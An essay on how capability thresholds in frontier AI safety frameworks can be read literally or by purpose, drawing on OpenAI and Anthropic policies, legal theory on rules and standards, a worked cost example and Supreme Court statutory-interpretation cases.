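# Literal and purposive readings of capability thresholds in AI safety commitments

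## What a capability threshold is and where its meaning can be disputed

A capability threshold is a description of something an AI model must be able to do before a particular safety duty applies. Companies that build the most advanced models publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, policies that name the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Most thresholds are part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, the developer will put safeguard Y in place or stop work until it can. Some laws now use the same idea. Somebody has to decide whether a particular model can do X and what Y requires, and they can follow the promise's wording or its purpose. The two readings often give the same answer, but when they differ, the choice between them can determine whether a company releases a model or continues training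 it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for example, that a model can meet in either of two ways. The model can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet had the chance to fix) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", using tools but no human help. Or it can devise and carry out a novel cyberattack on a well-defended target, start to finish, given only a high-level goal. If a model meets the threshold, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

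An OpenAI employee applying that row to a half-trained model would need to know whether it covers models still in training, how many systems count as "many", and whether high scores on a set of hacking exercises prove the capability or only suggest it. The employee would also need to know who decides, how sure that person must be, and exactly what has to stop.

### Five points of dispute

The employee's first worry is about scope, meaning which models and activities a commitment covers. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment, including some agents that only its own staff use, if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. But the Critical row concerns development, which begins long before anyone proposes a deployment. If OpenAI's predictions point to a severe risk before release, it will choose a checkpoint,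 a saved copy of the unfinished model, and assess that. Read literally, the testing rules therefore don't cover an unfinished model that nobody predicted to be dangerous, even though the duty to halt would apply to it if anyone knew what it could do. A reader who starts from the purpose of the rules would test that model too.

Most of the imprecise wording is in the capability description. A model that defeats two well-defended programs may not have defeated "many". A strict reader could also insist that a model which finds only the gravest flaws has not met the condition of "all severity levels". Nobody worried about catastrophe would want that result, and OpenAI states in the same row that its concern is lone actors hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

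Most thresholds are impossible to test directly, so testers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these commitments, gives the example of weapons of mass destruction in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The ideal experiment would ask determined novices to produce and release a real weapon with a model's help, and compare them with a group that had no model. Testers cannot run that experiment, so they approximate it, most often with question sets that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an easier test probably lacks the capability, but one that does well may or may not have it. OpenAI's automated tests have preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts can draw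 more out of the same model. OpenAI's policy therefore treats a score as evidence about the threshold, while some other policies define a threshold as a score, as Anthropic does in a case discussed below.

A determination is the formal decision, by a named person or body, that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a "holistic judgment". The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it. All of these people work for the company or sit on its board. They also need a burden of proof, but the Critical row doesn't set one. The row describes what a model "can" do and leaves open what happens when nobody is certain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filled that gap for its own policy. In *Reflections on our Responsible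 Scaling Policy* (2024), it committed to showing that a dangerous capability was absent or else acting as though it were present. Treating a model as over the threshold because the developer cannot rule it out is called a precautionary designation, and it has become common. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that treated their own models this way in 2025, releasing them with extra safeguards because testing could not exclude meaningful help to novices building biological weapons.

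The last part of a threshold is the consequence, which is what the developer must do once a model crosses it. OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" applies only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, the commitment lets OpenAI resume development once it has written down a standard, even if no safeguards are running. A purposive reading would require the safeguards to be running first, but it would allow safety testing during the halt, since that testing might show how to contain the model. OpenAI had to decide how to apply the commitment in August 2026, when it suspected that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some of the work and let the rest continue under tighter security.

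### Words and purposes

A literal reading applies a provision according to the ordinary or defined meaning of its words. For example, someone reading literally might decide that a model that has broken into two systems has not broken into "many". A purposive reading applies the provision to serve its writers' aim. Milder versions stay within what the words allow, for instance by taking "many" to mean enough systems to make a catastrophe possible. Stronger versions depart from the wording, and would count a model that finds only grave flaws as meeting the threshold despite the phrase "all severity levels".

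How much literal and purposive readings can disagree depends on how a threshold is written. Anthropic (2023) used both main kinds of threshold in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model could reach level 3 by succeeding at least half the time, overall, on a listed set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. This is a bright-line rule, which depends on a precise fact, so two people with the same results should reach the same answer. A model could also reach level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. This is a standard, a norm stated in general terms whose content somebody settles when applying it. Literal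 and purposive readers disagree most over numbers and half-precise words like "many". They tend to apply standards in much the same way, because nobody can apply the word "substantially" without some thought for what the policy is meant to prevent.

For example, a developer might promise that if a model solves at least 60 of a fixed set of 100 hacking exercises, it will release the model to the public only with a strict misuse filter. The aim is to keep strangers from getting a tool that can hack into hospitals and power companies.

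The developer's new model solves only 48 because the test software cuts it off after ten minutes. In a longer trial, the same model takes over a realistic copy of a hospital network without help. Read literally, the rule lets the developer leave the filter out, even though the rule's purpose plainly calls for it. Lawyers call this under-inclusion because the rule misses a case that its purpose covers.

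A year later, a much smaller model solves 75 because copies of the answers were in its training data. It solves none of the exercises that are newly written. The filter is now required under the threshold's wording, even though it isn't needed for the threshold's purpose. This is over-inclusion, where a rule applies to a case outside its purpose.

The problems in both stories can arise when testing real AI models. Karnofsky warns that a model that does badly in tests may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools, and that a model that does well may only have memorised similar tasks.

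A purposive reading therefore requires the filter for the hospital-breaking model and removes that requirement for the small one. The developer interprets the rule in both cases, and in both it would save money by skipping the filter. If it could choose a different method for each model, it could read the rule literally for the dangerous one and purposively for the harmless one, and never install the filter. A one-way purposive reading prevents this by letting purpose add to the duties in the text but never subtract from them. The drawback is that the harmless model must keep its filter until somebody amends the rule.

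Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with overcautious tests by amendment. If a model set off a test and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, training would pause. If analysis then found the test far too cautious and confirmed that the model was nowhere near dangerous, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed. This process was laborious for a good reason. Anthropic had designed its tests to go off somewhat below the capability level it feared, so that a model still in training could not overshoot that level. A developer that dismisses such an alarm because the model "isn't really dangerous yet" is appealing to the threshold's purpose, but it gives up the safety margin that the early alarm was designed to provide.

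The policy also covered models that testers had underrated. If a deployed model turned out to be able to pass the tests, Anthropic would halt deployment to new customers and review the existing ones. The response procedure had no such step for a model that was dangerous in a way the tests did not measure, though the broadly worded condition on misuse might still have applied to it.

After eight months under the policy, Anthropic conceded in its *Reflections* that it was ambiguous in places. Anthropic still saw value in specifying beforehand which test results would be alarming, because clear commitments help a company resist pressure to relax its standards when a product is due. But it acknowledged that this approach might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds".

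### From voluntary promises to law

Anthropic drew on a design that the researcher Paul Christiano and the evaluation group ARC Evals, now METR, were developing, and committed to pausing whenever its ability to build larger models got ahead of its ability to make them safe. OpenAI followed within months; *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's original framework to December 2023. The rule at that time, as Karnofsky quotes it, used a four-step scale. With safeguards in place, a model had to score "medium" or below for OpenAI to release it to users, and "high" or below for OpenAI to develop it further.

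In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks of this sort. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below them. Those thresholds are levels of risk. A capability is only a sign that the risk may have arrived, so a company that turned the Seoul promise into a list of capabilities had already interpreted it.

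That September Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed the connection, set out the idea at length under the name "if-then commitments", a term Karnofsky credited to an earlier paper. Karnofsky saw part of the idea's appeal as political, because people who thought dangerous AI was imminent and people who thought it might never come could accept the same promise. The first group would expect it to be triggered soon, and the second would expect it to require little more than some testing. This makes a purposive reading harder, because parties who agreed on the words but disagreed about how great the danger was may have had no single shared purpose for a later reader to apply. Karnofsky also thought that voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run, and that it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

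Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. From 2026, regulators could enforce some of what companies had previously only promised. Anthropic was finding its own thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently anyone could rule that out. Two weeks later, it replaced its whole framework, in part because models had come close to thresholds and no one could establish whether they had crossed them.

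For most of this history, developers reported that their models fell short of the most severe levels, and the exact wording of those levels had few practical consequences. That changed on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026).

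*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a 10 November filing for its planned share offering, said it had determined that it met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models, which the policy allows because its wording covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. By then METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

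## Legal and economic theory on following a rule's words or its purpose

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the best-known example of a rule whose words and purpose conflict, a ban on taking vehicles into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart concluded that general words have "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases". A judge can simply apply the rule to cases in the core, but has to consider what the law ought to be when deciding cases in the penumbra.

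In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply published alongside the lecture, Lon Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, but it's hard to believe that the rule against vehicles was meant to keep it out. Fuller thought that ordinary cars seem like easy cases only because any likely purpose of the rule, whether quiet or pedestrian safety, would exclude them. On this view, readers consult the rule's purpose even in core cases and don't notice because the answer is so obvious.

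Fuller's other example is more useful for safety thresholds. A statute fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the other man has betrayed the law. This purposive reading makes the rule more lenient for the passenger and stricter for the other man. In the earlier story about hacking tests, the passenger corresponds to the model that had memorised the answers, and the man with the blanket to the model that ran out of time. The judge gains nothing from either verdict, but the developer judging those models had money at stake.

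Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks that Fuller was right about the problem and wrong about language. Fuller suggested that the truck might not count as a vehicle in this context. But the example is troubling only because the truck is a vehicle; nobody would worry about a memorial bed of poppies. Words carry enough shared meaning to give an answer, and sometimes the answer is bad. Hart later conceded that a legal system could use purpose, rather than wording, to mark out a rule's core. That makes the method of reading something for an institution to choose, and the meaning of "vehicle" cannot make the choice for it. (Researchers have since tried versions of the park rule on ordinary readers.)

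Schauer also separates two kinds of unclear wording. Some words are vague from the start, as "many" is in OpenAI's threshold for critical systems. Others seem precise until an unforeseen case arises, a problem philosophers call open texture. The philosopher J. L. Austin's example was a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. More careful drafting can reduce vagueness, but no drafter can anticipate every odd thing a future model might do.

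### Why follow a rule to a bad result?

The main philosophical defence of following a rule's words over its purpose comes from Schauer (1991). *Playing by the Rules* treats rules as a way to divide power among decision-makers, and *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) sets out the argument more briefly and extends it. Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation with a reason behind it. A state sets the minimum driving age at sixteen because it wants responsible drivers, knowing that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some older people drive badly. An official who looked past the age to the reason in every case would be using the rule only as a rule of thumb. Schauer reserves the word "rule" for a generalisation that officials treat as "entrenched", meaning that it gives them a reason to follow its terms even where those terms fit the purpose badly.

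By this definition, a developer that sets its threshold aside whenever the threshold's purpose seems to allow it has a general intention to be careful and an example of when care might be needed, rather than a threshold with exceptions.

The argument for entrenchment is that although following a rule faithfully produces some silly results, letting people depart from it when they think the result is silly can produce more errors, because they misjudge which results are silly. Schauer asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten, even though the six will be obvious. One of the article's examples is a police officer who wants to tap a suspect's phone without the court order that the law requires. The officer may be right that this tap would do only good, but a decision to allow such exceptions would apply to every officer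 who felt equally sure. Schauer doesn't claim that following rules always leads to fewer mistakes, and thinks the answer depends on which officials are deciding and in what setting.

Schauer also argues that rules matter when one body makes them and another applies them. Where a single decision-maker does both, he says, rules have "little or no role to play". For example, the US Constitution requires senators to be at least thirty. If Congress decided that thirty-five was now a better measure of maturity, most people would object even if they agreed, because revising the Constitution is not Congress's job.

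This is awkward for frontier safety frameworks because the same company writes the threshold, applies it and can amend it. A company can partly separate these roles internally, as Anthropic did by requiring its board to approve changes to overcautious tests. That requirement arguably did more than the numerical pass mark to make the threshold binding. A precise rule may constrain very little, as Schauer shows with the rule "Do not eat bats", which is perfectly specific but changes almost nobody's behaviour. A developer can likewise write a precise threshold far above anything its next few models could reach.

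The people who write a rule and the people who must follow it can also have good reasons to want different things. An engineer with good evidence that a flagged model is harmless may have good reason to want to release it. The people who wrote the policy may have equally good reason to stop the engineer, because they had to plan for all the engineers who would be confident and wrong. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority. Alexander (1991), replying to Schauer in *The Gap*, describes it as central to the problem of law, where a gap can arise between what people have reason to do, all things considered, and what they have reason to make their rules require.

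Schauer considers a penalty scheme that might narrow the gap. Officials could depart from a rule without punishment if the departure turned out well, but would face a very severe penalty if it turned out badly, so they would depart only when nearly certain. Under such a scheme, a developer could release a model that it believed its test had wrongly flagged, but would face ruin if it was mistaken. But a company can lose no more than it owns, a catastrophe could cost far more than that, and a penalty imposed afterwards would not help the victims.

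According to Schauer, most American judges give rules presumptive force. They follow the words unless there is a very strong reason not to, and they check only briefly for one. A developer could do the same, but someone would still have to judge whether a reason was strong enough. A rule's purpose also serves broader purposes. A misuse threshold exists to prevent catastrophic attacks, and a company might say it wants to prevent them because it wants AI to go well for the world. It could then easily argue that the world is better off if it stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that it should therefore release the model. A purposive reader has to stop at the threshold's own purpose, or the method becomes doing whatever seems best.

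### What divides textualists from purposivists

American lawyers have a similar dispute about statutes. Purposivists traditionally held that Congress passes laws to achieve some aim, so judges should follow a law's purpose over its words when the two conflict. Textualists answered that judges must apply the text that Congress enacted. By the 2000s, some scholars doubted that the two camps differed much. Textualists accepted that words have meaning only in context, and purposivists had begun asking what a reasonable person would take a law's aim to be, relying less on guesses about what legislators privately wanted.

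In *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, Manning (2006), a textualist, argued that the remaining difference between the two sides is which kind of context they put first. Textualists give priority to semantic context, which is evidence of how a reasonable person uses words, while purposivists give priority to policy context, which is evidence of how a reasonable person solves problems. In interpreting OpenAI's cyber threshold, a textualist would ask what security engineers mean by a "hardened" system, while a purposivist would ask which systems a sensible person would want to protect from a model that can attack without human help. Both would read the rest of the policy, and they might well agree.

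Manning puts a law's words first because laws are compromises. One group of legislators wants a strong law and another wants none, so they settle on a law with limited reach, even if the limit is awkward. The exact wording is their only way to mark that limit. If judges later move it to serve the law's overall aim, the group that bargained for it loses what it won, and legislators can no longer make reliable deals.

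How well this applies to a capability threshold depends on who agreed to the threshold. It applies easily to legislation, and fairly well to the promises that sixteen companies made around the Seoul summit. It applies less well to a policy that one company writes for itself. Staff who wanted a strict threshold and staff who wanted a loose one may have struck a bargain, but outsiders seldom know its terms. Unlike a legislature that no longer sits, the company can also still explain what it meant, though its explanation is less reliable if it comes in the week of a product launch.

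Nelson (2005) explains the divide differently in *What Is Textualism?*, arguing that all mainstream interpreters look for the meaning that the legislature intended, within certain limits. Textualists expect to find that meaning more often by following relatively rule-like methods, and they are more willing to settle doubtful cases in favour of a rule-like reading. If Nelson is right, the choice between the approaches depends on how much one trusts the interpreter, which is also the conclusion of Schauer's argument about error.

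### Who pays to give a law its content

Economists analyze the same choice by comparing costs. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers do that work before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, much of the work falls to drivers, who must guess how a court would rule, and then to the court, which decides after the event.

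Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to apply, so which is cheaper depends on how often the law will apply. Suppose a rule costs an extra F to write, and each application costs r under the rule and s under the standard. Over n applications, the rule is cheaper if n(s − r) is greater than F. If the research behind a rule costs an extra $1 million and saves $10,000 per application, it pays for itself after 100 applications. A speed limit applies so often that it recovers its extra cost almost at once. A law on a rare industrial accident might never recover it, and lawmakers would do better to write a standard and leave a court to work out the details if the accident happens.

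In Kaplow's model, people are also more likely to comply with rules than with standards, because they can more easily find out what a rule requires. Engineers can plan for a specific score at which they must stop, but they may need lawyers to tell them what counts as "substantially" increasing a risk, and they may not bother to ask.

Judged only by how often they are applied, capability thresholds should be standards. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and each makes a formal determination a handful of times a year. Thresholds are also short-lived. Anthropic and OpenAI each replaced their first frameworks within two and a half years, whereas in the example above, a developer making ten determinations a year would need a decade to recover the cost of its rule. Companies test models more often than they release them, so the true count is higher, but it is still far below the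 number of cars on a road.

Other parts of Kaplow's model fit capability thresholds less well. The model assumes that lawmakers can work out a rule's content in advance if they spend enough. For thresholds that nobody can test directly, such as those for biological weapons, no realistic amount of spending would achieve this, which also favours standards. But in Kaplow's account, an adjudicator decides what a standard requires after people have acted. A voluntary framework usually has no outside adjudicator, and a court that defined reasonable care after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it. The developer ends up deciding what the standard requires, at the time when delay would hurt it most.

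The high stakes also weaken the cost comparison. If a wrong decision could cost billions, it hardly matters whether the developer spends $100,000 or $1 million making the decision. Accuracy and honesty matter far more than administrative savings, and the frequency of cases is no guide to who will be accurate or honest. The model still helps explain why companies find detailed thresholds expensive to write and quick to go out of date, but it cannot justify letting a company define its own duties late and in private.

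Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. Lawmakers can write detailed rules as well as simple ones, so the common complaint that rules are crude and catch the wrong cases doesn't apply to every rule. The developer in the hacking example could have promised to install the filter if a model solves 60 exercises or breaks into a realistic network in any trial, unless it fails newly written exercises and an outside tester agrees that it had memorised the old ones. That rule would handle both of the troublesome models, but it would take more work to write and check, and a third model could still do something that nobody thought of.

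### When the reader is the party bound

In *Interpretive Choice* (2000), Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar whom Schauer cites on the case for sticking to a rule's text, argued that the choice between methods of reading statutes should depend on the abilities of real institutions. Actual judges have limited time and information, so a method that would work well for an ideal judge may work badly for them. Vermeule had earlier criticised the US Supreme Court's understanding of the legislative record behind one of its most famous purposive decisions, in a case about a church that hired a foreign pastor. Carol Chomsky later defended the Court. That specialists still disagreed about the law's purpose after more than a century suggests that a busy court could easily get a law's purpose wrong.

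A developer knows far more about its model than a judge knows about most subjects, and it can ask the people who wrote the threshold what they were worried about. Unlike a judge, though, it has a product to sell. The legal maxim that no one should be a judge in their own cause applies here, even if the developer is honest. A team that has spent a year on a model will tend to see an alarming result as a flaw in the test, often sincerely. Discretion lets a well-informed reader correct a rule's mistakes, but it loses much of its value when the reader benefits from finding mistakes in one direction.

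This gives a developer's critics a good reason to insist on the literal words. But a literal reading still leaves the developer plenty of room to game the threshold. A company that cannot reinterpret "60 exercises" can still choose how long each exercise runs, which tools the model gets and which version of the model to test. It may even have chosen the number 60. Under a strictly literal rule, a model that scores 59 is below the threshold even if the company arranged the tests to produce that score. A purposive reading by someone other than the developer might be the only way to stop this.

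A one-way purposive reading is meant to address both worries. A threshold's purpose can be used to include a model that scored 59 in a rigged test, but not to exempt one that scored 61. This approach needs defending because lawyers are often more comfortable using purpose to narrow a rule than to extend it. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest adjustment, while using the sign to turn away bears and pigs seems a larger claim of authority. Schauer adds that this impression depends on whether one thinks it worse for officials to use too much power or too little. With police officers and judges, it is reasonable to worry more about too much. But a developer that narrows its own threshold is excusing itself rather than sparing someone else from official power, and strangers bear the harm if it is wrong.

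Judges already use presumptions that favour one side. *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism* distinguishes semantic canons, which generalise about how English speakers use particular constructions, from substantive canons, which rest on policy. A one-way reading would be a substantive canon. A familiar canon for criminal statutes resolves real doubt in favour of the accused, who is bound by the statute but did not write it.

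Besides keeping needless safeguards in place, one-way reading can block sensible exceptions. For example, on a strict one-way reading, OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" would also stop any safety research that counts as development. A company may also start promising less if it expects readers to use a promise's purpose only to broaden it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how the choice depends on the reader. Suppose developers build 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches 7 of the dangerous models and also flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes society an average loss of 100, and putting a needless safeguard on a safe model causes a loss of 5.

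Under a literal reading, developers follow the test. They release 3 dangerous models without safeguards, at a cost of 300, and install 9 needless safeguards, at a cost of 45, for a total of 345.

An impartial reader who may use a rule's purpose to add or remove duties does much better. Suppose this reader catches 2 of the missed models and clears 6 of the false alarms. That leaves 1 miss and 3 needless safeguards, for a total of 115.

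A self-interested two-way reader adds no duties and removes as many as possible. This reader clears all 9 false alarms but also removes the safeguards from 3 of the 7 dangerous models that the threshold caught. That leaves 6 dangerous models without safeguards and brings the total to 600. Compared with the literal reading, this saves 45 in needless safeguards and adds 300 in harm.

A one-way reader can add duties but not remove them, so all 9 needless safeguards stay. An impartial one-way reader still adds the 2 missed models, for a total of 145. A self-interested one does not want to add duties, so the total is 345, the same as for a literal reader.

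| Reading | Dangerous models without safeguards | Safe models with needless safeguards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 3 | 9 | 345 |
| Two-way purposive, impartial reader | 1 | 3 | 115 |
| Two-way purposive, self-interested reader | 6 | 0 | 600 |
| One-way purposive, impartial reader | 1 | 9 | 145 |
| One-way purposive, self-interested reader | 3 | 9 | 345 |

The policy's designer has to choose a method before knowing which kind of reader will apply it. Let p be the chance that the reader is self-interested. The expected loss from two-way reading is 115(1 − p) + 600p, or 115 + 485p, which equals the literal reading's 345 when p is about 47%. A designer choosing only between those two methods should allow two-way reading if p is lower than that.

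If p is the probability that the reader is self-interested, one-way reading has an expected loss of 145(1 − p) + 345p, or 145 + 200p. This equals the expected loss from two-way reading when 285p = 30, or p is about 11%, and is lower when p is higher. One-way reading also has a lower expected loss than literal reading unless p is 100%, when the two are equal. The break-even probability is low because the extra freedom of two-way reading saves only 30 with an impartial reader, the loss from 6 needless safeguards, but adds 255 with a self-interested one.

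This result depends heavily on needless safeguards doing little harm. If the harm from each one is 20 instead of 5, perhaps because it delays a useful medical model, the break-even chance between two-way and one-way reading rises from 11% to 50%. The break-even chance between two-way and literal reading rises from 47% to about 73%. Once the harm exceeds about 33, two-way reading is the least harmful even if the reader is certain to be self-interested, because restricting 9 safe models then does more damage than releasing 3 additional dangerous ones. Two people can therefore agree about the developer's motives but disagree about how to read its promises if one thinks a pause in development would be ruinous and the other thinks it would be a nuisance.

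The figures also depend on two assumptions, that impartial readers never add a needless safeguard by mistake and that nobody games the test. Dropping the second weakens the case for literalism more. If a self-interested developer can arrange its testing so that the same 12 models score below the threshold, the literal reading also leads to a loss of 600 and no longer offers any protection that two-way reading lacks. One-way reading fails in the same way if the developer is the only reader. It does better only if someone else can see how the developer ran the tests and invoke the threshold's purpose against the developer.

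## How courts have read statutes when words and purpose diverge

People have long arranged their affairs to fit the wording of rules, and courts have had to decide whether to allow it. *Heydon's Case*, decided by the Court of Exchequer in 1584, arose from Henry VIII's closure of England's religious houses. The clergy of a college at Ottery, in Devon, leased some of their land to Heydon for eighty years and then surrendered the college to the king. A father and son named Ware already held part of that land for life. Other religious houses that expected to close had also been granting long leases, so Parliament passed a statute that cancelled any lease from the previous year if somebody else still had an "estate or interest" in the land for life or for a term of years.

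The Wares were copyholders, tenants whose title was an entry in the manor court's records, and they formally held the land at their lord's will. Lawyers argued at length over whether that was an estate for life. The judges decided that it was, which made Heydon's lease void. They said that a court interpreting any statute should ask what the law was before, what mischief it had failed to prevent, what remedy Parliament chose, and why. The court should then prefer the reading that suppresses the mischief, along with any "subtle inventions and evasions" for continuing it. Reading this statute by its purpose made it stricter, which benefited the Crown, whose revenue the Exchequer handled. But the judges also agreed that a statute's general words would not extend to copyhold land if that would harm the lord or the tenant.

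America's best-known purposive decision made a statute more lenient. In 1887 a New York church hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its pastor. A federal law penalised anyone who helped a foreigner migrate under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", with exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not for clergy. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court admitted that the contract fell under those words but excused the church. It wrote that conduct could be "within the letter of the statute and yet not within the statute" if it was outside the law's spirit and its makers' intention.

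The Court had some good evidence of that intention. Congress had acted against employers who shipped in cheap unskilled workers, and nobody had complained to it about a surplus of ministers. A Senate committee had noticed that the wording was too broad and would have preferred "manual labor", but the session was ending, so it left the bill unchanged and trusted readers to read it that way. The Court also argued at length that Americans were a religious people and that no American legislature could have meant to act against religion, which is much weaker evidence about a labour law.

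Congress had already added ministers to the exceptions in 1891, but too late to help this church. Vermeule and Chomsky later argued about the legislative record behind the decision. Textualists also object that Congress did not vote on a committee's expectations. The conservative magazine National Review calls the Court's principle a "canon of nontextualism".

### The textualist turn

Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the Supreme Court in 1986, led the campaign against this way of reading. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Supreme Court (2020) showed how far it had succeeded, though the result surprised many of its supporters. Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker in Georgia, lost his job soon after joining a gay softball league. The Court also ruled on the cases of a gay skydiving instructor and a transgender funeral home employee. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire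 people "because of" their sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, asked whether the employer would have made the same decision if the employee's sex alone had been different. Under that test, an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, has fired him because of his sex.

Few people in 1964 expected the law to apply this way. Gorsuch thought this didn't matter when the words were clear, and noted that few had expected the law to protect men from sexual harassment either. He also suspected that people would not raise the objection neutrally. When prisoners sought protection under a disability law, Pennsylvania argued that Congress had never had prisons in mind, though nobody had made the same argument about post offices. A developer that argues nobody meant a threshold to cover its new model deserves the same suspicion, because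 it has an interest in the answer.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent was also textualist. He distinguished the literal meaning of separate words from the ordinary meaning of a phrase. A "cold war" could literally be any war fought in winter, and an "American flag" any flag made in America. He argued that few people would describe firing a man for being gay as firing him for being a man, and that many later laws listed sexual orientation separately from sex. Following the literal meaning, in his view, deprived citizens of fair notice. Jonathan Skrmetti, whose state, Tennessee, had supported the employers, concluded in *The triumph of textualism* that all nine justices were textualists who disagreed only about which kind to be. Justice Elena Kagan had once said that "we are all textualists now", but she took it back in a 2022 dissent in which she accused her colleagues of being textualists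 only when it suited them.

The majority's reading gave employers more duties than the drafters had in mind. Literal readings excuse people from duties only when the words are narrower than the purpose, though they have a reputation for doing so more generally.

### A tangible fish and a federal exchange

In 2007 an officer inspecting John Yates's fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico found 72 red grouper shorter than the legal minimum of 20 inches, most by an inch or less. The officer told Yates to leave them in crates until the boat reached port. Yates instead had a crewman throw them overboard and replace them with other fish from the catch, which were also slightly too short. Prosecutors charged him under a law that carries up to twenty years in prison for destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress had passed the law after the energy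 company Enron collapsed and its auditor destroyed documents.

In *Yates v. United States* (2015), five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under the statute at issue. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four of them, limited the phrase to things used to record or preserve information. She relied on the law's heading, which mentioned only records, and on the neighbouring words "record" and "document". She added that covering every physical object would have made another section of the same act almost redundant. Justice Samuel Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the question was close. He pointed out that the law also punished anyone who "makes a false entry in" one of the listed objects, which he thought made little sense for a fish.

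Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Scalia and two others, thought the words were broad but clear. Purpose also supported her reading, because Congress wanted to close a gap in an older law that punished people who persuaded others to destroy evidence of any kind, but not people who destroyed it themselves. She wrote that someone who hides a murder victim's body is no less guilty than someone who burns the victim's diary. Kagan agreed that the law was bad and its penalties excessive, but thought only Congress could fix it.

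Both opinions claimed to serve the law's purpose, which Ginsburg took to be preventing corporate cover-ups and Kagan took to be preventing the destruction of evidence. Congress plausibly wanted both, so the outcome depended on how generally each justice described the law's purpose. Readers of a cyber threshold could likewise disagree about whether it exists to keep lone attackers out of power stations or to prevent any serious harm from automated hacking.

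Four months later, in *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court decided whether about five or six million people would keep help paying for their health insurance. The Affordable Care Act made insurers cover sick people without charging them more. It also required most people to buy insurance or make a payment, and gave many of them tax credits to help them afford it. Each state could set up an insurance marketplace, called an exchange, and the federal government would run one in any state that did not. But the act's formula for the credits referred to insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State", and 34 states had not established one.

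Four Virginians who didn't want insurance argued that their federal exchange was not established by the state, so its customers could not receive tax credits. Without the credits, insurance would cost them more than 8% of their income, which would exempt them from having to buy it. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six members of the Supreme Court, conceded that their argument from the wording was strong and that he was departing from the "most natural reading". He based this partly on the rest of the act. Every exchange had to offer plans to "qualified individuals", which the act defined as residents of the state that established the exchange. On the natural reading, federal exchanges would have had no qualified customers.

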